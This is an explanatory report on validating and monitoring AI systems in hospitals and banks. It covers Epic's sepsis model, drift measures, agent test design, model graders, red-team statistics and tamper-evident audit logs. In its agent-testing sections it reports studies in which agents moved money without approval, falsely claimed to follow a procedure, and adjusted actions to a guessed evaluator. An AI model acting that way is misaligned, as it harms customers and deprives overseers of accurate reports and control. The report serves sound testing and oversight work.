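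The comparison is fairest if the hospital chooses at random which wards or patients get the model. *AI as an intervention* (2025) acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and suggests using silent trials to help decide which models deserve one. A before-and-after comparison is cheaper but much easier to misread. Dutta and colleagues discuss one in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

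### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals rely on a vendor's figures. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital had chosen, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). About 12% of those alerts were correct, and the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in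 time, so it added little to what clinicians had already noticed.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis and different judgements of when it began. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who attributed the disagreement to these differences and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. He described two problems with Epic's approach. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

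Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that the analysis didn't account for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Epic also said that the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid-response team screening broadly but not for doctors and nurses on the wards, and that customers could see the full formula. Epic's point about the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, but a higher threshold would have pushed the share of missed cases above 67% and left the AUC unchanged. Its point about tuning is stronger, though it also means that hospitals should not have relied on the published figures until they had tuned and tested the model themselves.

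Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites, and estimated an AUC of 0.65 (uncertainty range 0.61 to 0.70), which is below Epic's whole range. They also found that Epic's readmission model and end-of-life index fell short of Epic's figures, but its index of patients at risk of deteriorating had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80. Vendors' figures are therefore sometimes accurate, but a buyer can't tell in advance which ones are.

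#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of infection together with organ damage. Three independent studies from 2026 tested this version on large groups of patients. The table shows the share of alerts that were correct in each study, at a sensitivity of about 60%.

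| Study | Setting | Hospital visits | AUC, one score per visit | AUC, every score | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems, live, locally trained | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham, silent, locally trained | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three Tufts Medicine hospitals, silent, not locally trained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% |

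Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the first version silently in the background at the four health systems, and the second version outperformed it at every site. The second version's results were also in line with the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The two AUC columns differ because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, while the usual test takes only one score from each visit, typically the highest. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, so earlier false alarms about the same patients didn't count. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole visit, but most of those visits were short (a median of 4.7 hours, against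 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which left little time for a false alarm. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The other two teams found a much smaller drop. Local training may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not raise its AUC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. Counting by visit and counting by score are both valid. Counting by visit suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, while counting by score is closer to the experience of a nurse who gets repeated alerts.

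The studies also reach different conclusions about how to handle false alarms. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a time after the first, and calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to patients who later develop sepsis often setting off a false alarm early on, which then silences the correct alert. A hospital should therefore test the model with the silencing rule it plans to use, not just the model's scores.

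The choice of definition also affects a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same visits and found 5,832 cases with one, 3,881 with another and 2,366 with the third. The same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Buyers can't properly interpret a vendor's AUC until they know what the vendor counted as a case.

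Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

Local training helps but needs a lot of data. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had about 11,200 visits between them in five and a half months. At that rate, a hospital that size would need almost three years to collect enough data, and by then its oldest records might no longer reflect its current patients.

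### Monitoring the inputs

A model that passes all these tests can still get worse after launch, so firms repeat their measurements while it is in use. The most direct check is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what later happened. In lending, this takes time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that predicts defaults over 12 months, which a bank can't fully check until the 12 months are over. In the meantime, banks check whether applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build the model.

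The most widely used measure is the population stability index. The bank divides an input, such as income, or the model's score into groups called bins. It then compares the share of people in each bin when it built the model (expected) with the share now (actual):

index = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half the applicants were homeowners when the bank built the model, and now 60% are. Homeowners contribute 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50), or about 0.018, and non-homeowners contribute −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022. These add up to an index of about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. A 50/50 split would have to move to about 66/34 to reach 0.1, and about 74/26 to reach 0.25.

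These cut-offs have no firm statistical basis. Du Pisanie and colleagues object that the cut-offs ignore the number of bins and the number of people, even though small samples produce larger values by chance. If a bin was empty when the bank built the model and now has someone in it, the index is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can also dominate the total and set off a false alarm. For example, a group that grows from 1% to 8% of applicants adds about 0.15 to the index by itself.

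That paper proposes treating the index as a formal statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. This would deal with small samples but not with very large ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that, with 100,000 customers, a standard test would flag a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% as significant, even though few bankers would consider it important. They suggest a simpler measure for non-statisticians, the share of the two distributions that overlaps. For the homeowners, the overlap is 90%, because 50% of applicants are still in the first bin and 40% are still in the second.

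An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every file. The index jumps and many customers' scores get worse, but nobody has become less likely to repay. In this case the bank should correct the input, because rebuilding the model on the inflated counts would help only until the campaign ended.

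A low index can also be misleading. If one input shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted risk may hardly move, so a bank should check each input as well as the final score. A more serious problem is that the index doesn't measure the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose loan applicants have the same incomes and debts as before, but higher interest rates and food prices leave them with less money for their payments, and one group's default rate rises from 5% to 8%. Every bin has the same share as before, so the index is exactly zero, even though the model now badly underestimates that group's risk. A bank can detect this kind of drift only with data on outcomes.

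### When outcomes arrive late, or the model changes them

Even after the outcomes are known, a small number of cases may not be enough to tell whether a model is accurate. Du Pisanie and colleagues use the example of 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%, so a bank would expect five defaults in a year. If eight defaulted, the bank might suspect the model, but a correct model would produce eight or more defaults about 13% of the time if the defaults were independent. With 10,000 customers and 800 defaults instead of the expected 500, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

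Before the year is over, a bank can look at early signs such as missed first payments and compare them with the early payments on older loans whose final outcomes it knows. These signs are less reliable than the defaults themselves, and a change in the rules on payment holidays could distort them, but they may give several months' warning.

A harder problem is that using a model changes the outcomes by which the firm will judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat them early and prevent half the cases, so the records show only 20 correct alerts instead of 40. More effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate. If the hospital then retrains the model on those records, the new version will underestimate similar patients' risk.

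The error can also go the other way and make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection partly because a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) list this as a limitation. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed noticeably after the new model went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Wong and colleagues add that the problem is widely recognised and has no standard solution.

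Lenders have a similar problem. A bank that refuses everyone above a certain risk score can count its bad loans, but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. A hospital can't so easily withhold alerts from a random sample of patients once doctors believe that the alerts save lives. This is a good reason to run a model silently for long enough before launch, because that may be the hospital's last chance to measure it without the alerts affecting the results.

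When monitoring shows a real decline, the firm can adjust the threshold, recalibrate the model, retrain it or withdraw it. A retrained model is a new version, so the old test results no longer apply to it. For a medical device, the maker may also need the FDA's approval, unless the change falls within a plan the agency has already authorised.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* analyses a 2024 national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record system. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch.

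Fewer hospitals had tested all or most of their models. The shares were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a separate analysis of 2023 data, in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. These numbers are close to ONC's 2023 figures for testing all or most models, so they are probably a better measure of how common thorough local testing was than the 80% of hospitals that had tested at least one.

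In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked whether their models had been tested for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said no. For bias, 21% didn't know. The survey asked for a response from the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital would probably have trouble producing test results for a regulator.

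The survey is also likely to overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and ONC weighted the answers to allow for this, but it still relied on hospitals' own reports. A "yes" could mean a six-month silent trial with results for each age group, or a few hours reviewing the vendor's slides. The survey also doesn't show whether a bad result ever led a hospital to change or withdraw a model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

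*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, whether or not it was connected to their record system. The paper gives no figures on how many had tested their predictive AI.

In the 2024 data, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to report testing it locally. These hospitals also have the fewest patients to test it on. A small hospital could pool its results with similar hospitals nearby. Alternatively, it could ask the vendor for test results from similar hospitals, then run the model silently for long enough to count the alerts. Even if too few patients develop sepsis in that time to measure sensitivity, the hospital will learn roughly how many alerts a day its nurses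 should expect.

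## Testing generative systems and agents

A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults against records of who later defaulted, but it has no comparable record of correct replies for a chatbot. If a customer asks why the bank charged a $35 fee, hundreds of different replies would be acceptable, and many others would sound equally good but be wrong. Testers therefore have to define failure before they can measure how often the chatbot fails.

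The same customer question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Answers also depend on the prompt (the firm's standing instructions to the model) and the documents the system retrieves. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Testing Strategy for Enterprise AI Systems* that a single update by the vendor can change how the model responds to every prompt in an application.

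Some methods for testing predictive models still work for generative systems. If a system only sorts incoming letters into five categories, the firm can measure its sensitivity and specificity in the usual way. Silent running and limited release are also still as useful. But firms need a different kind of test programme for free text and actions, and US banks have to design theirs without help from the regulators' model guidance, which excludes these systems.

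### Unacceptable outcomes and test cases

Suppose a bank wants to release an agent that answers questions about fees and can refund up to $50 without a supervisor's approval. The team first writes down what the agent must not do, in terms specific enough to check, such as "Never tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't."

Engineers tend to list the failures they have already seen. To make the list more complete, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Out-of-scope advice is easy to overlook because it may be correct. If the fee agent gives a customer sensible advice on refinancing a mortgage, the bank may have provided regulated advice without meaning to. Zhou based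 the categories on earlier literature and on experience with one assistant in clinical research software, so they are reasoned but untested. Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit has a shorter list, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack.

The team then builds test cases, preferably from real work. A random sample of last year's enquiries shows what customers usually ask, but it may miss rare but dangerous requests, so experts write those by hand. The two sets should stay separate because only the random sample can be used to estimate how often the agent will fail. For each case, an expert notes which facts the reply must contain, which claims it must not make, and which actions the agent may take.

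Tests on simulated cases can mislead, as a trial in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) illustrates. TORTUS, a company whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, tested two safety features. One removes statements that the transcript doesn't support. The other screens text typed by clinicians for instructions outside the product's purpose. A model judged whether each note contained an unsupported statement that could affect a clinical decision. With both features on, the share of notes with such a statement fell from 56% to 10% in simulated consultations, but only from 39% to 20% in real ones.

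The screening feature helped in the simulations but had no significant effect in real use. Testers had typed a prompt meant to change the software's behaviour into every simulated consultation, whereas real clinicians used the prompt box in only 15% of consultations and rarely tried to misdirect the software. Many of the simulated patients had infections, while heart conditions were the most common problem among real patients.

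If the system retrieves documents, the team should test the retrieval separately from the writing, as Badagi and colleagues recommend. If the fee agent quotes last year's fee, it may have found an old fee schedule, or it may have found the current one and misread it, and the two faults need different repairs. A correct answer can also hide a fault. If the agent retrieved the old schedule but the fee has not changed since, the test will pass until the fee changes.

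All this takes experts' time. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative applications with 16 specialist testing firms. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The pilot did not compare testing with and without experts, so this conclusion rests on practitioners' experience.

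### Repeated runs

A single run of each case can give the wrong verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. For about 7.5% of the prompts, one run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs. Estimating how often a prompt fails takes more runs than finding the majority verdict. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Both studies used safety prompts, so the numbers may differ for bank or hospital work. A firm on a budget could run ordinary cases three times and dangerous ones at least 20 times.

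There are two ways to summarise repeated runs, and they can give very different impressions. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent, then over *k* runs:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

probability that every run succeeds = pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is almost 100%, while the chance that all eight succeed is 43%. The first measure suits a programmer who can try again until the code works, but a bank sending payments needs the second. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out both formulas, adds that an agent can be consistent without being correct, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

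*CFAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 40 construction-finance tasks. The best agent succeeded on 67% of single runs, but it succeeded in all five runs on only 38% of the tasks, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. If its chance of success had been 67% on every task, it would have succeeded in all five runs on about 14% of them. The agent must therefore have been reliable at some tasks and erratic at others, and a firm that knew which tasks it did reliably could restrict it to those.

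*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind in banking, gave four models 50 tasks in two simulated banks, eight times each. The models fully completed between 34% and 55% of their attempts. On the 25 tasks that involved conversation with a simulated colleague, Grok 4.7 succeeded at least once on 22 but did not complete any task in all eight attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least once on only 14, but completed five of them every time. GPT-6.1 Sol's results may be more useful to a bank that wants to automate a few narrow jobs. The strongest models available in December 2026 might do better, and performance in a real bank could be better or worse.

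### Grading by rule, by expert and by model

A short program can check whether an agent refunded the right amount to the right account, and testers should use such rule-based checks wherever they can. Experts can then grade what requires judgement, such as whether a reply would mislead a customer. But experts are slow and expensive, and running 500 cases ten times each produces 5,000 replies, so many firms use a second language model as a grader.

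*FINCOSMOS* (2026) shows how much a test's results can depend on its rules. Agents and a plain model worked on trading strategies for a simulated user, who was satisfied in 35 of 150 sessions. All 35 failed at least one check run by a program, and 29 lacked the records needed to reconstruct the strategy's returns. If the test had used only the checks graded by a model, 17 of the 35 would have passed. Two of the program's checks were so strict that almost every session failed them, but even without those two, only two of the 150 sessions would have passed.

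Before relying on a model grader, a firm should compare its grades with experts' grades. Simple agreement can be misleading. If experts pass 90 of 100 answers and the grader passes all 100, they agree 90% of the time, although the grader has found none of the faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

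Here the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Model graders do well on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared a model grader with trained annotators on 3,864 items about one model's answers and found 95.4% agreement. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three models judged whether a chatbot had given in to the patient in 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. The panel's kappa with each physician was about 0.94 to 0.96, as high as the physicians' kappa with each other. But one physician judged that the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% of conversations and the other in 11%, while the panel never used that category.

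Results are worse where grading takes clinical judgement. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians graded 50 answers without seeing the grades given by four models. Individual models' agreement with the stricter clinician, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.55. GPT-5.5 had the lowest agreement and passed 17 answers that the clinician had failed. Pooling the models' grades helped little, since even when all four had to pass an answer, kappa was 0.56, about the same as for the best single model. Graders that are too lenient are more dangerous for a hospital than ones that are too strict. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 answers.

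Agreement also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which a grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A vendor will probably quote the first figure. Agreement between two model graders is even weaker evidence. In Rupawalla's test, a second model agreed with the first on about 97% of the graded items, but both might have made the same mistakes, and both were among the models under test. Earlier research summarised in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that graders can favour longer answers and their own output, though a later study found no bias towards length.

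*AI Consilium* (2026) concludes from the mixed evidence that a firm should validate a grader separately for each criterion, since a grader that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at judging safety. The validation sample also needs enough faulty replies. If 5% of replies are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about ten faulty ones, too few to tell whether the grader catches 60% or 90% of them. The firm can add known faulty replies to the sample, as long as it doesn't use the enriched sample to estimate how often the agent fails.

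### What a clean result proves

Suppose the fee agent handles 300 test cases without a single unauthorised refund. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

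(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, or up to 200 unauthorised refunds a month if the agent handles 20,000 requests. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Fixing that one case and rerunning the same 300 trials doesn't bring the bound back to 1%, because the team has now adjusted the agent to fit them.

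The rule depends on the trials being independent, and test cases often aren't. Testers may write ten versions of the same question, or run each of 30 cases ten times. If the agent misunderstands one case, it will probably fail most of the ten runs, so 300 runs contain much less information than 300 separate cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction. With *m* runs per case and a correlation ρ between runs of the same case:

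effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 clean runs, this gives approximately:

| Test | Correlation between runs of a case | Effective trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, once each | – | 300 | 1% |
| 30 cases, ten times each | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 cases, ten times each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 cases, ten times each | 1 | 30 | 10% |

Kaur warns that the correction is only a first approximation, but it explains why repeated runs can't replace a wide range of cases. Repeated runs show only how erratic the agent is on the cases the team thought of.

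An imperfect grader weakens the result further. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 300 tests with no recorded failures mean that the rate of detectable failures is below 1%, so the real rate could be as high as 2%. In general, the upper bound is 3/(n × s), where *n* is the number of tests and *s* is the share of failures the grader catches.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. If none of the 300 customers wrote in Spanish, the agent could fail with every Spanish speaker and still get a clean result. Adding more English cases would not reveal this. Kaur compared two well-known sets of safety prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks, but a firm can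 learn little from them about ordinary customers. A random sample of the requests the firm receives is a better basis for the bound, and the firm needs to update the sample as its customers and products change.

### Release thresholds and retesting

The team should set its release thresholds before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the agent has already met. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a minimum for each measure and advises against combining them into one score. In a combined score, high consistency could offset payments that broke the rules. For the fee agent, the thresholds might be zero unauthorised refunds in 600 independent cases and a wrong fee in no more than 2% of replies.

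An agent that passes all 600 test cases could still have a failure rate of 0.5%, or 100 unauthorised refunds a month. If the bank can't accept that, a better solution than a bigger test is probably to have the payment software reject any refund over $50 that lacks a supervisor's approval, whatever the agent tries to do. That would be cheaper and safer, and the team could test the limit like any other software.

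A threshold should also reflect harm because, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) points out, a statistically significant change may not matter clinically. NHS England faced a similar problem when it tested a tool that summarises hospital notes. The team replaced the tool's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on two weeks of synthetic notes. The new summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because the newer model included more information. The team's criteria called for no measure to get significantly worse. Statistics couldn't settle the trade-off, so someone had to judge whether fuller summaries were worth the loss of readability.

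To check summaries, which have no single right answer, the same team had clinicians write 49 questions that should be answerable from a good summary. A model answered each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compared the answers. If the notes contained an answer and the summary didn't, the summary scored zero on that question.

Firms should rerun their tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the agent's tools. They should also run a fixed set of cases regularly, since a vendor may not announce every update. A small set will catch only large changes. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Research offers little further help with retesting. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component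 Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents by subject and found 105 on how agents behave but only 14 on whether the results stay valid over time.

### Checking an agent's actions

Tests of an agent need to check its steps as well as its final answer, because a step along the way may cause harm. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had $10,105.91 left over from a truck sale. The customer wanted to keep some of it for payroll and use the rest to pay down a loan, but hadn't given an amount. In one attempt, the agent asked for the amount and was told $6,000. In another, the same model put the whole sum in the customer's current account without asking, and the simulated bank manager later told it to leave things as they were. A test that checked only whether the manager was satisfied would have passed both attempts. The second failed under Rupawalla's rules, and would have failed even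 if the agent had correctly guessed $6,000, because it had no instruction to move the money.

Such errors were common. In nine tasks that required approval, the agents went ahead in 255 attempts. In 41 of these, the action did not match an approval, including 31 in which the agent had no approval at all. Grok 4.7 had no violations, and the other three models had between 11 and 17 each. Agents also stopped too early. Across the tasks without conversation, they reached an acceptable decision 574 times but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of those attempts.

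A correct total can hide errors too. In another task, the agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. They paid out exactly $40,000 in all 32 attempts, but gave the partners the wrong shares in 15 of them.

Testers therefore run agents in a copy of the firm's systems with fictitious accounts. Afterwards, they compare the final balances with the correct ones, check that each approval came before the payment it covers, and compare the agent's statements with its recorded actions. Rules like these are usually better than requiring one exact sequence of steps, since there may be several acceptable ways to do the job. Replaying a case several times also helps, because identical final decisions can hide differences in how the agent reached them, as *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out.

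Testers can't treat an agent's own account of its work as evidence. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time, without shortcuts. In all 60 sessions under default conditions, the agents failed to follow the procedure, often after agreeing to it. Nine people who read only the agents' text could not identify any of the 15 sessions in which an agent had complied. When the shortcut tool was unavailable, compliance rose from 0% to 75%, so a firm that wants a procedure followed should remove the tools that make it easy to skip. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably, but this remedy doesn't depend on the model.

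Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. During the development of Rupawalla's tasks, a Gemini model split one credit into two because, according to its written reasoning, the evaluator needed to see two deposits. The customer got the right amount, but the agent had acted on a guess about the grading. Firms can reduce this problem by running the agent silently on live requests, with its payment tool disconnected, and comparing its proposed actions with what staff did. This shows only the first steps of a longer task, since the agent never sees the results of the actions it proposes. A small release with low payment limits can test the later steps.

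### Adversarial testing

Ordinary test cases mostly represent honest customers. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a system break its rules, either through their own messages or through text in the documents it reads. This testing matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a successful attack can make an agent move money or change a record.

Kaur explains why a clean result from such a test is hard to interpret. A skilled tester adapts each attempt to the last reply, so a campaign of 100 attempts counts as one trial, not 100. The value of the result depends on how well the campaign distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones. Suppose the testers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If they fail to break the bank's agent, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of their earlier value. If the testers would instead break 85% of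 the safe systems, the odds fall only to two thirds. To estimate how often the testers break unsafe systems, the bank can have them attack a version known to be weak. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers break them, so a buyer should ask the vendor for that figure.

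## Audit trails: reconstructing what a system did

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone can reconstruct a particular decision or action. Firms need one because testing can estimate how often a system will go wrong but can't establish what happened to a particular customer. Most software already keeps logs, but engineers usually design them for finding crashes, and a system can wrongly refuse a customer without crashing.

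### What a log needs to contain

In this invented case, the bank from the previous section has released its fee agent. On 3 June, a customer asks the bank to refund three $40 overdraft fees because its app was down and she couldn't move money in time. Refunds over $50 need a supervisor's approval. The agent recommends refusal, the supervisor agrees, and the agent tells the customer. In September she complains, and an investigator has to find out why the bank refused.

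| Field | What it holds in this case | What the bank can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and identity | A case number shared by every system involved, the customer, the supervisor's own login, and times from one clock | Which records belong together, and who did what first |
| Input | The customer's exact message and the account data the agent received | Whether the agent had been told about the outage |
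| Model and prompt version | The vendor's version number, the settings, and the bank's standing instructions as they read that day | Whether a later fix covers this case |
| Retrieved material | The passages the agent received from the bank's policies, with each document's version | Whether the agent had the wrong policy or misread the right one |
| Tool calls | Each request the agent made to another system, and the reply | Whether the agent checked the outage records |
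| Output | The recommendation to the supervisor, and the message to the customer as sent | What the bank told the customer |
| The human's action | The supervisor's decision and reason, the time spent, and what was on the screen | Whether the supervisor reviewed the case or just clicked |

The investigator finds the case number from the customer's account and reads the entries in order. The customer's message mentions the outage. Under version 14 of the prompt, which was in use that day, the agent was to follow the fee policy when the bank had caused a fee. The agent checked the outage records, which confirmed that the app had been down for seven hours. The entries up to this point all support the customer.

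The agent then searched the bank's policies and recommended refusal on the grounds that outages under 12 hours don't qualify. The current fee policy contains no such rule. The log gives the title of the document the agent retrieved but not its text or version, and the bank overwrites the file whenever the policy changes, so the bank can't tell which of three explanations is right. The policy may have contained a 12-hour rule in June, in which case the agent applied it correctly. The agent may have retrieved an out-of-date copy, or it may have invented the rule. The bank can refund the $120 anyway, but it doesn't know whether to clean up its document store or retest the agent, or how many other customers were wrongly refused.

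The log also doesn't record what was on the supervisor's screen. It shows that the supervisor clicked "agree" nine seconds after the case opened, which is hardly long enough to read the customer's message. But if the screen showed only the agent's recommendation, more time wouldn't have helped, and the bank should redesign the screen before it blames anyone.

Storing the retrieved passage would have taken a few kilobytes. Firms can easily overlook a field like this because nobody misses it until someone disputes a decision. A simple way to find such gaps early is to ask someone who didn't build the system to reconstruct a few recent decisions from the log alone.

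### Protecting the log

A log is weak evidence if the people whose work it records can change it, so firms restrict who can write to it. Ideally, the system can add entries, but nobody, including the team that runs the system, can alter or delete them. In practice, someone usually has administrator rights over the storage, so firms can also use a technique that reveals changes.

Hash chaining relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest. Each log entry stores the digest of the previous entry, and its own digest covers that stored value as well as its content:

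digest of entry n = H(content of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

Here H is the hash function. The digests in this example have four characters, while real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:10 Agent recommends refusal | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:09:31 Supervisor agrees | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 14:09:33 Agent sends message to customer | a93b | 51d0 |

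Suppose someone later changes the content of entry 2 to "Supervisor agrees after checking policy". Its digest becomes 2f68, but entry 3 still holds a93b, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every later entry, which an administrator with full access could do quickly. The bank can guard against this by sending the latest digest every day to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its external auditor. A rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether someone has deleted the newest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

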